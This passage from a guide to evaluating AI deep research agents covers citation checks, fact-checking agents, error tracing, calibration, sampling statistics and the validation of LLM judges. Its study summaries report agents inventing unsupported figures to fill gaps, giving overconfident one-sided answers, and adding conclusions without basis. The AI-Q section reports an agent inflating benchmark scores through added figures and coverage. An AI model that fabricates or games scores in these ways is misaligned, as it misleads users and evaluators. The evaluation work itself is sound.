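| Statement | Source cited | Sources that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of older people in 2020 | Census | Census, UN |
| Food is their largest expense | UN | Household survey |
| Most own their homes | None | Household survey |
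| Their transport spending will double | Household survey | None |

One of the three citations is correct, so citation accuracy is 33%. The report uses one of the four possible correct citations in the last column, so its citation thoroughness is 25%. One statement in four has no support in any listed source. The writer can fix the statement about food by citing the household survey, but must find new evidence for the one about transport or delete it.

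In DeepTRACE's tests, citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. In You.com's deep research mode, 74.6% of statements had no support in any listed source, compared with 97.5% in Perplexity's. The Perplexity figure is hard to reconcile with Fan and colleagues' finding that 56% of Perplexity's citations had full support. The DeepTRACE judge's ratings of support also correlated only moderately with people's ratings (0.62).

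A third study, the OPPO AI Agent Team's *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), used FACT and found an even stranger result for Perplexity: a citation accuracy of 5.25% with 29 effective citations per report. If the accuracy was similar across reports, each would need more than 500 cited claims to have 29 effective citations, whereas Fan and colleagues found 25 cited claims per report. A fault in extracting citations or fetching pages is at least as likely an explanation as terrible citations. With such a low score, it is worth opening a few of the failed pages by hand before blaming the agent.

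A report can also have good citations but leave many claims uncited. In a test on 50 questions, 87.6% of the citations by Nvidia's open-source agent AI-Q passed Hirsch and colleagues' check, but only 64.5% of the statements that needed support had it.

### Judging the source and checking uncited claims

A cited page can support a claim and still be wrong, outdated or inconsistent with other sources. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) also describes the risk that people may write pages to steer agents towards inaccurate answers. An auditor therefore has to look beyond the sources the report cites, which also allows them to check uncited claims.

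*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent for checking reports called DeepFact-Eval. It reads the whole report for context, searches for documents from several angles and summarises them. It then queries each document for details the summary left out, and repeats the process until it has enough evidence or runs out of budget.

To get reliable human verdicts for testing such checkers, the researchers asked doctoral-level specialists to check reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. About four in five of these claims contained planted errors, so the specialists must have missed at least about a quarter of the errors. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from successively stronger AI checkers.

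With GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval agreed with the final answer key on 83.4% of claims, compared with 58.5% for the best older checker, which relied on search snippets. DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim, or $116 for a report with 100 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut this to $21 per report, but accuracy fell to 76.3%. These scores may overstate its accuracy, because two of the three review rounds used its own verdicts to revise the answer key.

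Excluding the planted errors, 27.0% of the claims in the test set were unsupported. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues chose important and risky claims, so the rate for whole reports is probably lower.

The MiroMind Team (2026), in *MiroEval*, extended an earlier method called DeepResearchEval. A checking agent searches for evidence on each factual claim, cited or not, and labels it right, wrong or unknown. These are the results for five commercial products on 70 questions:

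| Product | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Wrong per report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3,335 | 170 | 496 | 2.4 |
| Manus Wide Research | 1,972 | 191 | 459 | 2.7 |
| Claude Research | 2,838 | 338 | 910 | 4.8 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 4,039 | 526 | 1,068 | 7.5 |
| Kimi Deep Research | 3,702 | 595 | 1,256 | 8.5 |

Kimi had the best score of the five for writing and analysis and Manus had the worst, so a reader who judged by polish would have trusted the less reliable agent. MiroMind's own best agent made 161 wrong claims, the fewest in the test, a result that needs independent confirmation. The checker ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini, and may have marked some claims "unknown" only because they were too hard for it to verify.

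### Looking for what is missing

Checking each sentence in a report doesn't reveal what the report omits, so the auditor needs a separate list of what it should contain. The auditor should write this list before reading the report, because a fluent report makes its selection of topics seem natural. For Japan, the list might include people who live alone, the difference between official projections and whether the forecast is in today's prices. Reports from other agents can suggest more items. Benchmarks use rubrics for the same purpose, some of them based on experts' published articles.

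DeepTRACE automatically checks whether answers to questions about a debate leave out one side. It labels each statement as for, against or neutral, and counts an answer as one-sided if it has no statements for or none against. By this measure, 54.7% of answers from GPT-5's deep research mode and 94.8% of those from Microsoft's Copilot were one-sided. The measure is lenient, since a single statement for the other side is enough to pass.

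Evaluators can also compare the report with the agent's trajectory. MiroEval scores how well the report covers the run's findings, and how well the report's main conclusions trace back to the run. OpenAI's product scored 83.6 out of 100 on the first measure but 59.0 on the second, where no system scored above 63.3. Agents apparently keep most of what they find, but also add conclusions with no visible basis in the research. Commercial products may show only part of a run, which would lower their scores on the second measure.

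### Where in the run errors begin

On short-answer questions, the stage where an agent fails depends on the test. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) labels each failed run by the earliest stage from which the agent couldn't recover. On BrowseComp, about 78% of failures began with a poor choice of search direction. On GAIA, only about 6% did, and more of the failures came when the agent combined its evidence.

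Failed tool calls are a poor predictor of whether an agent's final answer is correct. Yu and colleagues examined every step of one agent's runs and found tool or page errors in 72% of steps on GAIA, where it answered 63% of questions correctly. On BrowseComp, 25% of steps had errors, but the agent answered only 17% of questions correctly. Agents often recover from a blocked page by trying another one.

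For reports, the broadest analysis comes from the OPPO team. Five language models described the failures in about 1,000 reports, and the researchers worked with experts to group these into 14 types. The most common were:

- inventing plausible but unsupported content (19.0% of failures)
- gathering too little information (16.3%)
- shallow analysis (11.1%)
- departing from the requested content or format (10.7%)
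- misunderstanding the request (10.6%)
- failing to verify important or conflicting facts (8.7%)

The team assigned 39% of failures to writing, 33% to retrieval and 28% to reasoning and planning. These are shares of failures, not of reports. A failure doesn't always begin at the stage where it appears. Agents tended to invent content when they also searched too little, which suggests that they often invent facts to fill gaps in their evidence.

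Yu and colleagues studied 100 runs of each of two research agents on DeepResearch Bench. GPT-5 labelled the errors from the full trajectories, and a run could have more than one:

| Runs with this result | Open Deep Research, GPT-5 | Step DeepResearch, Step-3.5-Flash |
|---|---:|---:|
| No error found | 44 | 13 |
| Drifted from the request | 51 | 7 |
| Invented content to fill gaps | 25 | 80 |
| Ignored contradictions or relied too much on one source | 10 | 23 |

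The agents' FACT scores were fairly close, at 0.47 and 0.41, but they failed in very different ways. One mostly needs reminders of the user's request, while the other needs instructions that allow it to leave gaps. Since the agents differ in both harness and model, the study can't show which caused the difference. GPT-5 may also have graded runs by its own model too leniently.

Hirsch and colleagues traced errors through multi-agent systems. For each faulty sentence in a report, they first tested whether the lead agent's text followed from the material it received and kept the right citations. If it did, they ran the same test on the sub-agent that supplied the material, and continued back to the original page. On a sample of 50 sentences, the automatic test gave the same verdict as people in 76% of cases.

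In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports were attributed to the lead agent, even though only 30.9% of the sentences sampled from it were faulty, compared with 70.8% from the research sub-agents. One reason is that many of the sub-agents' sentences never reach the report. Another is that each error is attributed to the last agent that made a mistake. If a sub-agent invents a figure and the lead agent then loses the figure's citation, the error is attributed to the lead agent. The 84.7% is therefore a better guide to where errors could last have been prevented than to where they began.

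About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were invented content, and the rest were citation mistakes. In TrajectoryKit, which used a small model throughout, 95% were invented content. Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple fixes on AI-Q: replacing the sub-agents' notes with extracts from the sources, and telling the lead agent not to use information without a citation. Each fix raised the share of supported statements from 64.5% to about 70%. The standard errors were three to four points, so chance could explain some of the gain. RACE scores hardly changed.

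In LifeSearch, Wang and colleagues describe three recurring failures among 12 agents but don't count how often each occurs. Agents stop to ask questions, use figures newer than the task allows, and write fluent summaries that leave out required names, dates, values or sources. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, the best agent, averaged less than 50% on 41 of the 203 tasks.

A developer can use these findings to work back from a fault in a report on Japan to its likely origin:

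| Fault in the report | Likely origin |
|---|---|
| No report, only a question | The agent stopped for clarification |
| Ten pages on nursing care and a paragraph on transport | The agent drifted from the request |
| Vague statements from a few sources | It stopped searching early or read only snippets |
| A correct figure for the wrong year | It didn't check the date of the page |
| A true claim with a missing or incomplete citation | The citation got lost between notes and report |
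| A precise figure that isn't on the cited page | The agent filled a gap while writing |
| One estimate where good sources disagree | It ignored the contradiction |

### Confidence that doesn't match the evidence

A writer is well calibrated if about 90% of the claims they make with 90% confidence are true. Research reports seldom give probabilities, so the evidence about their calibration is indirect. In a test of social bias, OpenAI's original deep research model answered 95% of clear questions correctly. On ambiguous questions, where the correct answer was "unknown", it scored only 63% because it often chose a definite answer. The test used short questions and a model from early 2025, but a model that did the same in a market report would give a confident forecast that the evidence doesn't support.

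Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call an answer overconfident if it is one-sided and gets the top score for confident wording. Deep research modes were overconfident less often than ordinary search modes, but mostly because their wording was less confident. Many of their answers were still one-sided.

In MiroEval, the checker could neither confirm nor refute 12% of the claims in reports from OpenAI's product and 19% of those in Gemini's. A well-calibrated report would mark many of these claims as uncertain, but MiroEval doesn't measure whether the reports did.

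The specialists who checked claims in the DeepFact study reported high confidence in their verdicts but were often wrong. Answer keys can also be wrong. OpenAI found that some of its model's answers about people had been marked as errors but were correct, because the key was out of date. For example, one well-known person had had more children since the key was compiled.

### A reader's spot check

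A reader can estimate a report's error rate without checking every claim:

1. Before reading the report, list what a good answer must contain.

2. Number the factual claims, including uncited ones, and choose 40 with a random-number generator. Choosing by eye tends to favour claims that are striking or easy to check.

3. Open each cited page. If a link fails, search for the title and look in a web archive before calling the source invented.

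4. Find the passage that supports the claim, and check the number, year, unit and group of people. Count a claim as unsupported if an important part of it isn't there. For an uncited claim, allow a fixed time, such as five minutes, to find a source.

5. For each supported claim, check who published the source and when, and whether an independent source agrees. Record false claims from wrong sources separately.

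6. Check every claim on which a decision depends, even if it isn't in the sample. Leave these extra claims out of the error rate, since they aren't random.

7. Compare the report with the list from step 1.

Suppose 4 of the 40 sampled claims are unsupported, which is 10%. A different sample would probably give a somewhat different result. For a sample of $n$ claims with an error rate of $p$, the Wilson formula gives an approximate 95% interval:

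$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

If 4 of 40 checked claims are unsupported ($p = 0.1$, $n = 40$), the interval runs from about 4% to 23%. A report with 120 claims then probably contains between 5 and 28 unsupported ones. Finding no errors in 40 claims is still compatible with an error rate of up to 9%, and finding none in 5 with a rate of up to 43%.

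The same uncertainty makes it hard to compare two products. If a second report has 8 unsupported claims out of 40, its interval is about 11% to 35%, which overlaps widely with the first report's interval. A retailer choosing between the products should sample claims from several reports from each, because a single bad source can cause many errors in one report.

The error rate also counts every claim equally. If the headcount for 2050 is wrong, the estimates for food, clothing, housing and transport are all wrong too, while a mistake about one supermarket chain may affect nothing else. For each failed claim, the reader should check which conclusions depend on it and recalculate those first.

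## Checking the automatic judge against experts

Almost every report score so far has come from an LLM judge, mainly because experts are too slow. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of investment reports, found that grading one report by hand took each annotator tens of hours. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 benchmarks whose scores were checked against human scores, and all 12 use an LLM judge.

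### How to test a judge

A developer can test a judge in four steps:

1. Choose a sample of reports by the kind of agents the judge will score, including some of similar quality.
2. Have at least two specialists grade each report separately, without knowing which agent wrote it or what the judge thought of it.
3. Measure how far the specialists agree with each other.
4. Measure how far the judge agrees with them on the same reports.

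The third step provides the baseline for evaluating the judge. If two specialists prefer the same report only 70% of the time, a judge that agrees with a specialist 70% of the time does about as well as a second specialist would.

Experts have to grade without seeing the judge's scores because people easily accept a plausible score they have already seen. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators saw a judge's scores and reasons for 254 criteria and called 97.5% of them reasonable. They might also have accepted scores a point higher or lower. Hwang and colleagues asked experts to reconsider cases where a judge had disagreed with them about whether a passage was relevant. The experts insisted on their own answer in only 15% to 17% of these cases. In the rest, they switched to the judge's answer or accepted it as a reasonable alternative.

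### Pairwise agreement, correlation and kappa

Pairwise agreement is the share of report pairs in which the judge and the expert prefer the same report. It is easy to understand, but it counts a narrow preference the same as a clear one.

Correlation uses the scores themselves. If experts give report $i$ a score of $x_i$ and the judge gives it $y_i$, Pearson's correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}},$$

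where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the average scores. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Suppose experts give three reports 2, 3 and 4 points and the judge gives them 3, 3.5 and 4. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the judge is too generous to the weak reports. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each verdict, then

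$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In CompareDR, Wu and colleagues found that their judge matched 69 of 80 human preferences, or 86.25%, with a kappa of 0.746. Rearranging the formula gives the chance level:

$$p_e = \frac{p_o-\kappa}{1-\kappa} = \frac{0.8625-0.746}{1-0.746} \approx 0.46.$$

Chance alone would therefore produce about 46% agreement. The judge's agreement rate was 40 percentage points higher, out of a possible 54, which is where the 0.746 comes from. Chance agreement is well above a third, despite the three possible verdicts, because the human reviewer seldom declared a tie.

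Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, can change whether a judge passes. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) tested four judges on 100 items from humanitarian situation reports and set the required agreement at 0.7. All four passed on raw agreement, but only Gemini 3.7 Flash passed on kappa. One of the other judges agreed with the human labels on 79% of items but had a kappa of 0.59.

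CompareDR's 86.25% should also be read with caution. One member of the project team judged all 80 pairs, so nobody knows how often a second reviewer would have agreed with the first. CompareDR missed all seven of the reviewer's ties and picked the opposite winner in four other pairs. With only 80 pairs, the 95% interval runs from 77.5% to 93.75%. GPT-5.5 reached 83.75% when simply given both reports and asked which was better, so the test doesn't show that CompareDR's more elaborate method predicts overall preferences any better.

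### DEER and expert guidance

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a more thorough test in *DEER*. Their benchmark has 50 tasks in 13 fields, and the judge scores each report from 1 to 10 on each of 101 fixed rubric items. For each task, a specialist also wrote guidance for the judge on what a competent report should establish, and a second specialist reviewed it. For a mathematical task on when a planning algorithm converges, for example, the specialist wrote that rewards must stay within bounds but can be positive or negative.

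To test the judge, the researchers took 15 tasks from five fields and three reports per task, 45 reports in all, from five deep research systems. Two specialists in the subject rated each report from 1 to 5 for overall quality. A rating took 1.5 hours on average, so the 90 ratings took about 135 hours. Han and colleagues then had five language models judge the same reports, adding one kind of help at a time:

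| What the judge received | Correlation with experts | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---:|---:|
| A request to rate overall quality | 0.63 | 68% |
| Five quality headings | 0.66 | 77% |
| Detailed rubric items as well | 0.64 | 76% |
| Expert guidance as well | 0.73 | 84% |
| One expert compared with the other | 0.81 | 79% |

The rubric items alone didn't help, but the guidance did. It also increased agreement among the five models from 0.33 to 0.55 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. The guidance probably helped because a model can follow an instruction to assess whether an analysis is sound but, without it, can't identify which mistakes a specialist would look for.

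With guidance, the judges' pairwise agreement was higher than the experts' own. This doesn't mean the judges are better than an expert, because each judge was compared with the average of two experts, which is steadier than either expert alone. The judges still trailed the experts on correlation. Each correlation comes from only three reports per task, averaged over the tasks, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

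### Agreement on other benchmarks

Hwang and colleagues collected published figures for the benchmarks DeepResearch Bench, DeepResearch-ReportEval (Fan and colleagues), ResearchQA, OpenScholar and DeepResearchGym. They also ran their own test on ScholarQA-CS2, a set of real questions about computer science. The table adds DEER, CompareDR, DRBench Pro and *Mind2Report* (2026), which covers commercial reports. A dash marks a missing figure.

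| Benchmark | Measure | Experts with each other | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DeepResearch Bench | Pairwise agreement | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| ResearchQA | Pairwise agreement | 84% | 75% |
| OpenScholar | Pairwise agreement | 68% | 50% |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | Pairwise agreement | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| DEER | Pairwise agreement | 79% | 84% |
| CompareDR | Pairwise agreement | – | 86.25% |
| DeepResearch-ReportEval | Overall agreement | – | 61.1% |
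| Mind2Report | Agreement rate | – | 94% |
| DeepResearchGym | Kappa | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| DRBench Pro | Macro-F1 | – | 0.893 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict, so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common one. DRBench Pro uses it to measure how closely Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts matched human-reviewed ones on 3,695 individual criteria in 12 reports.

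We can't use these figures to rank the judges, because deciding whether a report mentions a certain fact is much easier than deciding which of two reports is better. Agreement also depends on how ties are counted. On ScholarQA-CS2, agreement between experts is 55.0% if a tie and a preference count as disagreement, but 82.9% if they count as half an agreement. The choice of systems that wrote the reports matters too. When Hwang and colleagues kept only a good, a middling and a poor system out of six, agreement rose substantially because the differences were easier to see.

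Comparing the two figures within a row is more informative. On DeepResearch Bench, the judge agreed with experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other, but on OpenScholar the judge's agreement rate was 18 points below the experts' own.

Even a judge that often disagrees with experts about single reports can rank systems reasonably well, because some of its errors cancel out in the averages. On ScholarQA-CS2, Kendall's rank correlation between the judge and the experts was 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for individual reports. Without ties, 0.40 would mean that the judge and the experts ordered 70% of pairs of systems the same way. Excluding Elicit, whose reports the researchers had reformatted, raised the correlation for systems to 0.70. A retailer can therefore rely more on a product's average score over many questions than on the judge's score for the one report the retailer plans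 to use.

The choice of experts may also matter. Hwang and colleagues compared the judge with people who knew the general area of a question, and with people who had written questions on their own research topics. Overall agreement was 65.0% with the first group and 57.3% with the second. They conclude that judges resemble near-experts more than true specialists. That is plausible, but the groups judged only 60 and 75 pairs, on different questions, so the gap could be due to chance.

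### Two benchmarks for judges

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests eight automatic judges, with up to four kinds of instructions, on six sets of long texts that have expert verdicts. The texts include research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing and clinical reviews, and average about 9,250 tokens. The best combination of judge and instructions averaged 67.4% accuracy, and the average over all combinations was 56.4%.

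Rubrics helped most on DeepResearch Bench, where they raised average accuracy from 55% to 71%. On a new set of 640 reports with tables and original formatting, they raised it only from 42% to 48%. Judges also had to recognise ties, so accuracy below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. Chen and colleagues counted it as an error when a text was too long for the judge or the judge refused to score it.

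Judges did much better in *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which contains 331 groups of two, three or four reports. Reports in the same group are similar in length and have fairly close scores. GPT-4.1 chose the better report in 91.9% of pairs, but it had helped score some of the reports when the researchers built the test. The next best model, Kimi K2, was right in 87.5% of pairs. Putting four reports in the right order was harder, and the best model succeeded in 61% of cases.

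The labels may explain much of the difference between the two tests. Liu and colleagues started with scores from other LLM judges, then had them checked by three annotators who held doctorates or were studying for one. The annotators agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion, and the researchers discarded the cases that remained unresolved. This removed many of the hardest comparisons and may have left labels that are easy for a language model to reproduce. The lower scores in the first test are probably a better guide to how a judge does on reports that experts are unsure about.

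Liu and colleagues also found that judges are better at comparing reports than at scoring them separately, by an average of 24.8 percentage points for pairs. When judges scored one report at a time, they gave most reports 80 or 85 out of 100, which produced many ties. Du and colleagues added reference reports to DeepResearch Bench for a similar reason.

### Known biases

A long report can look thorough without answering the question. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule was uncertain. The report was about 12,000 tokens long but had only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. In DEER, however, the correlation between word count and score over 800 reports was −0.02. This suggests that not every judge rewards length, though a bias towards length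 could still go unnoticed if the longer reports were actually worse.

Precise figures and neat formatting can make weak evidence look strong to an automatic judge. In DeepResearch RewardBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred a report with no references because of details such as a "60.82% power reduction", even though it flagged that the citations might not be real. DeepSeek-V3 preferred a report four times as long as the other because it had diagrams, code and clear headings, although the longer report's main performance figures came from a single blog.

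Some judges favour whichever report they see first, and others favour the second. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of two clinical reviews, GPT-5.2 changed its choice in 55.6% of pairs and Kimi K2.6 in 23.3%. In CompareDR, GPT-5.5 reversed 6.5% of its judgements on research reports. Running each comparison in both orders, as CompareDR does, reduces this bias but requires twice as many judgements.

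A judge might score reports higher when they come from its own maker's models, perhaps because their style is similar to its own. CompareDR's comparison of judges showed no clear sign of this. A DeepSeek model ranked ChatGPT as highly as GPT-5.5 did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked Google's product last. But the comparison covered only four products and 20 tasks, so it can't rule out a small bias that would matter in a close contest. A judge from a company with no product in the test is therefore safer.

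A judge may reject true information that is newer than its training data. One report in DeepResearch RewardBench correctly gave the box-office takings of the film *Nezha 2* as 15.4 billion yuan, or about 2.1 billion dollars. Qwen3 marked the figure as fabricated, and Gemini marked it as impossibly high. Qwen3 had also misread a Chinese unit, which made the amount ten times too large. A report with new population figures for Japan could lose points in the same way unless the judge can open the source.

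Using several judges helps less with weaknesses the models share than with those that differ from model to model. In 33 of the 52 wrong judgements that Liu and colleagues examined by hand, the judge had used criteria that weren't in the benchmark's rubric. All the judges they studied did this at about the same rate. The judges hadn't been given the rubric, so these errors are mainly an argument for giving it to them.

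### Why narrow criteria work better

Despite these problems, automatic scores may still be useful if the judge checks a rubric's narrow criteria one at a time instead of rating overall quality. People find such checks easier too. When two evaluators for DEER checked whether sources supported 100 claims, they agreed with a kappa of 0.80.

Yes-or-no verdicts also avoid disagreements about degree. In DRBench Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro's macro-F1 was 0.806 when it could also answer "partially", and 0.893 when Huang and colleagues counted "partially" as "no". The same change raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's macro-F1 from 0.630 to 0.865. Merging two answers is bound to remove some disagreements, but a developer who only needs to know whether a report covers a fact loses little information.

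Tests in other fields have found a similar pattern. In *BenGER* (2026), which covers German legal cases, a judge agreed most closely with lawyers' marks on parts with structured criteria and least closely on presentation. It was also less reliable on solutions by language models. For the correctness of the result, its correlation with human marks was 0.76 on solutions by people and 0.62 on those by models. Developers should therefore test a judge on agents' reports, even if it has done well on human writing.

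Even when an automatic judge's individual verdicts are reliable, the total score computed from them can match experts' overall ratings poorly. Three experts rated 72 reports for DRBench Pro, and the benchmark's combined score for breadth and depth had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with their overall ratings. A plain count of the same verdicts had a correlation of only 0.60. In CompareDR, scores from the tasks' original benchmarks, most of which use rubrics, matched 63.75% of the reviewer's preferences, 20 percentage points less than GPT-5.5 did when it read both reports. For the Japan question, a developer could use the judge to check head-counts, spending categories and stated assumptions, and have specialists compare a sample of the forecasts.

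## Using an expert's published report as the answer key

An automatic judge is most reliable when it checks narrow criteria, and one source of these criteria is a report that experts have already published. The developer turns the report's findings into a list of criteria, gives an agent the question the report answers but not the report itself, and counts how many findings appear in the agent's answer.

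An expert's published report allows only an indirect comparison between agents and experts, and it is easy to read too much into the scores. The report may show experts at their best, since they may spend months on it. Using it also takes less effort, because no expert has to take a test.

### From article to criteria

*DeepResearch Bench II*, which the team behind DeepResearch Bench released in January 2026, applies this method to 132 tasks in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. The team started with the tasks from its first benchmark and looked for openly licensed articles on similar questions, mostly in journals and institutional publications. It kept articles that needed wide reading and substantial analysis, and left out any whose findings depended on laboratory experiments. The chosen articles cover topics such as healthy-ageing policies in Japan and three other Asian countries,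 solid-state batteries, the magnetic compass of birds and the story elements of a manga genre.

The developers turned each article into a task in four stages:

1. **Extraction.** A language model read the article and wrote a research question with a list of yes-or-no criteria.
2. **Self-check.** The judge scored the article itself against the criteria. If the article met less than 90% of those for recall or analysis, the developers assumed that the model had invented some of them and had it start again.
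3. **Manual revision.** Annotators removed illogical and redundant criteria and clarified the wording.
4. **Expert review.** Specialists spent more than 400 hours in total refining the tasks and criteria. They checked that each required fact was publicly accessible and useful for the question, and that each required conclusion followed from the evidence.

This produced 9,430 criteria, or about 71 per task. On average, 53 of a task's criteria test recall of information, 13 test analysis and 6 test presentation.

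Each criterion states the correct answer, so a judge can recognise a wrong one without knowing the subject. For example, a report has to say that small cities lose workers because the available jobs don't match their skills, not just "give reasons" for the loss. In a test on ten reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human labels on about 92% of criteria and cost 25 cents per report. However, false statements on points the criteria don't cover don't lower a report's score.

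The agent must not find the article and copy it. *DeepResearch Bench II* names the article in the prompt and tells the agent not to use it, and its scoring code flags any finding that a report attributes to the article. But these measures can't stop a commercial product from reading the article without citing it, and the paper acknowledges that some leakage remained.

### The first scores

The developers tested eight products that were available in November 2025. The table gives the percentage of criteria that each one met:

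| System | Recall | Analysis | Presentation | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 39.98 | 49.85 | 89.16 | 45.40 |
| Gemini Deep Research (3 Pro) | 39.09 | 48.94 | 91.85 | 44.60 |
| Gemini Deep Research (2.5 Pro) | 34.91 | 51.91 | 90.24 | 41.98 |
| Doubao Deep Research | 34.83 | 49.43 | 83.51 | 40.99 |
| Qwen3-Max Deep Research | 34.18 | 48.04 | 74.59 | 39.25 |
| Grok Deep Search | 33.52 | 42.50 | 91.42 | 39.23 |
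| Perplexity Research | 33.05 | 44.47 | 79.34 | 38.58 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 22.95 | 35.89 | 86.13 | 29.89 |

Presentation scores are high partly because many of the presentation criteria are simple, such as putting the change in gold prices in a table. These scores hardly affect the total. Every criterion counts equally within a task, and about three quarters test recall, so the overall score mostly measures how many of one article's facts the agent also reported.

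All eight systems did better on analysis than on recall, although analysis is supposed to be the harder skill. One possible reason is that other good sources are likely to share an article's few main conclusions, but not necessarily its dozens of supporting facts, which its authors chose from many suitable ones.

Scores also varied by subject. OpenAI's agent met 53% of the criteria on the 15 finance and business tasks and 52% on the 12 health tasks, but only 35% on the 10 about education and jobs.

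### Scores since then

The best overall score has since risen above 50%. Biswas, Jain and colleagues (2026) reported in *How NVIDIA AI-Q Reached #1 on DeepResearch Bench I and II* that Nvidia's open-source agent AI-Q reached 54.50 in March 2026. In June, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported 61.95 for a system from the Chinese company Baidu in *DuMate-DeepResearch*. The company Mercor runs its own *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard with 130 of the tasks, where the highest score is 56.1%.

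These figures aren't directly comparable, because scores here also depend on the judge. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, the official leaderboard now has a version scored by GPT-5.5 from the text of the reports alone. On this version, OpenAI's o3 agent fell from 45.40 to 43.00 and Perplexity's from 38.58 to 33.65. Some of the drop may come from leaving out images and reports available only as PDFs.

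The LongCat team also used GPT-5.5 as the judge, so its September 2026 results give a better idea of progress:

| System | Recall | Analysis | Presentation | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3), rescored | 38.05 | 46.37 | 83.49 | 43.00 |
| Gemini (3.7 Flash) | 41.75 | 51.28 | 84.81 | 46.72 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 41.97 | 52.26 | 86.98 | 47.16 |
| Claude (Opus 5) | 44.37 | 51.15 | 81.02 | 48.18 |
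| LongCat | 46.42 | 60.69 | 83.13 | 51.35 |

LongCat scores 14 points higher than the older OpenAI agent in analysis and 8 points higher in recall, while the two are level in presentation. OpenAI's product improved by only about 4 points overall between the o3 version and the one based on GPT-5.6 Sol.

A higher score doesn't always mean better research. AI-Q can run several complete research processes in parallel and merge their reports. Another step then replaces vague claims with figures and adds comparison tables. These steps help it meet more criteria, because the benchmark rewards coverage and has no general penalty for errors. Hirsch and colleagues checked AI-Q's citations and found that about a third of the statements that needed support didn't have it.

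DuMate is an even clearer example, with the highest of these scores on DeepResearch Bench II but only seventh place of nine in CompareDR, where LongCat came second. The versions may differ, but a report could also contain a large share of an expert's findings and still be less useful to a reader than competing reports.

### Guidelines, surveys and related-work sections

*MedProbeBench* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 entries from the World Health Organization's classification of tumours, a standard reference for pathologists, as its answer key. An agent writes its own entry on the same tumour, with sections on topics such as diagnosis, genetics and prognosis. The researchers split the original entries into 5,133 claims and measured how many each agent's text contained. They also judged overall quality against 1,236 criteria and checked whether the cited sources supported the agent's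 claims.

The best of 17 systems scored 0.631 out of 1, which the researchers call a significant gap to expert level. The score is hard to interpret that way because it combines several measures. For one of these, agents get credit for finding the same references as the original:

$$\text{Search effectiveness} = 0.6 \times \text{recall} + 0.4 \times \text{quantity}.$$

Recall is the share of the original's references that the agent also cites. Quantity is the number of references the agent cites divided by the number in the original, capped at 1. An agent that cites as many references as the original, but none of the same ones, still gets 0.4, as would a pathologist who supported every claim with different but equally good studies.

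ResearchQA is much larger, with 21,400 questions in 75 fields and about 7.5 criteria per question. According to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some of ResearchQA's criteria come from experts' survey articles and others from a language model's own knowledge.

Two earlier benchmarks that *DRACO* surveys also start from academic writing. DeepScholar-Bench uses the related-work sections of scientific papers, and ReportBench uses published surveys. A related-work section is an unreliable guide to what a complete report should contain, because its writers have little space and choose the studies that best explain how their own paper differs. A survey is a better guide, but its writers still have to decide what counts as part of the subject.

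### The missing second expert

DeepResearch Bench II concludes from its first scores that there is "a substantial gap" between agents and human experts, but it reports no human scores. The comparison assumes that an expert would meet nearly all the criteria, and the only evidence for this is the article the criteria came from.

That article was almost certain to score well, because the model had to write new criteria if the article met less than 90% of the recall or analysis criteria. This is a sensible way to catch invented criteria, but it means the article's high score doesn't show how well experts do on the task. An agent's report would also score above 90% if someone used it as the answer key and applied the same check.

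A fairer comparison would be with a second expert who answered the same question without seeing the first expert's article. Here is an invented example for the Japan question. Expert A's article provides eight criteria, and expert B writes an equally good report that concentrates on different groups of customers:

| Criterion from expert A's article | Expert B | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the official head-count for 2050 | Yes | Yes |
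| States that food is the largest expense | Yes | Yes |
| Gives average spending by households over 75 | Yes | No |
| States that care fees will raise housing costs | Yes | No |
| Links lower transport spending to people giving up driving | No | Yes |
| Forecasts steady total demand until 2050 | No | No |
| Compares Tokyo with rural areas | No | No |
| States that clothing sales will shrink first | No | No |

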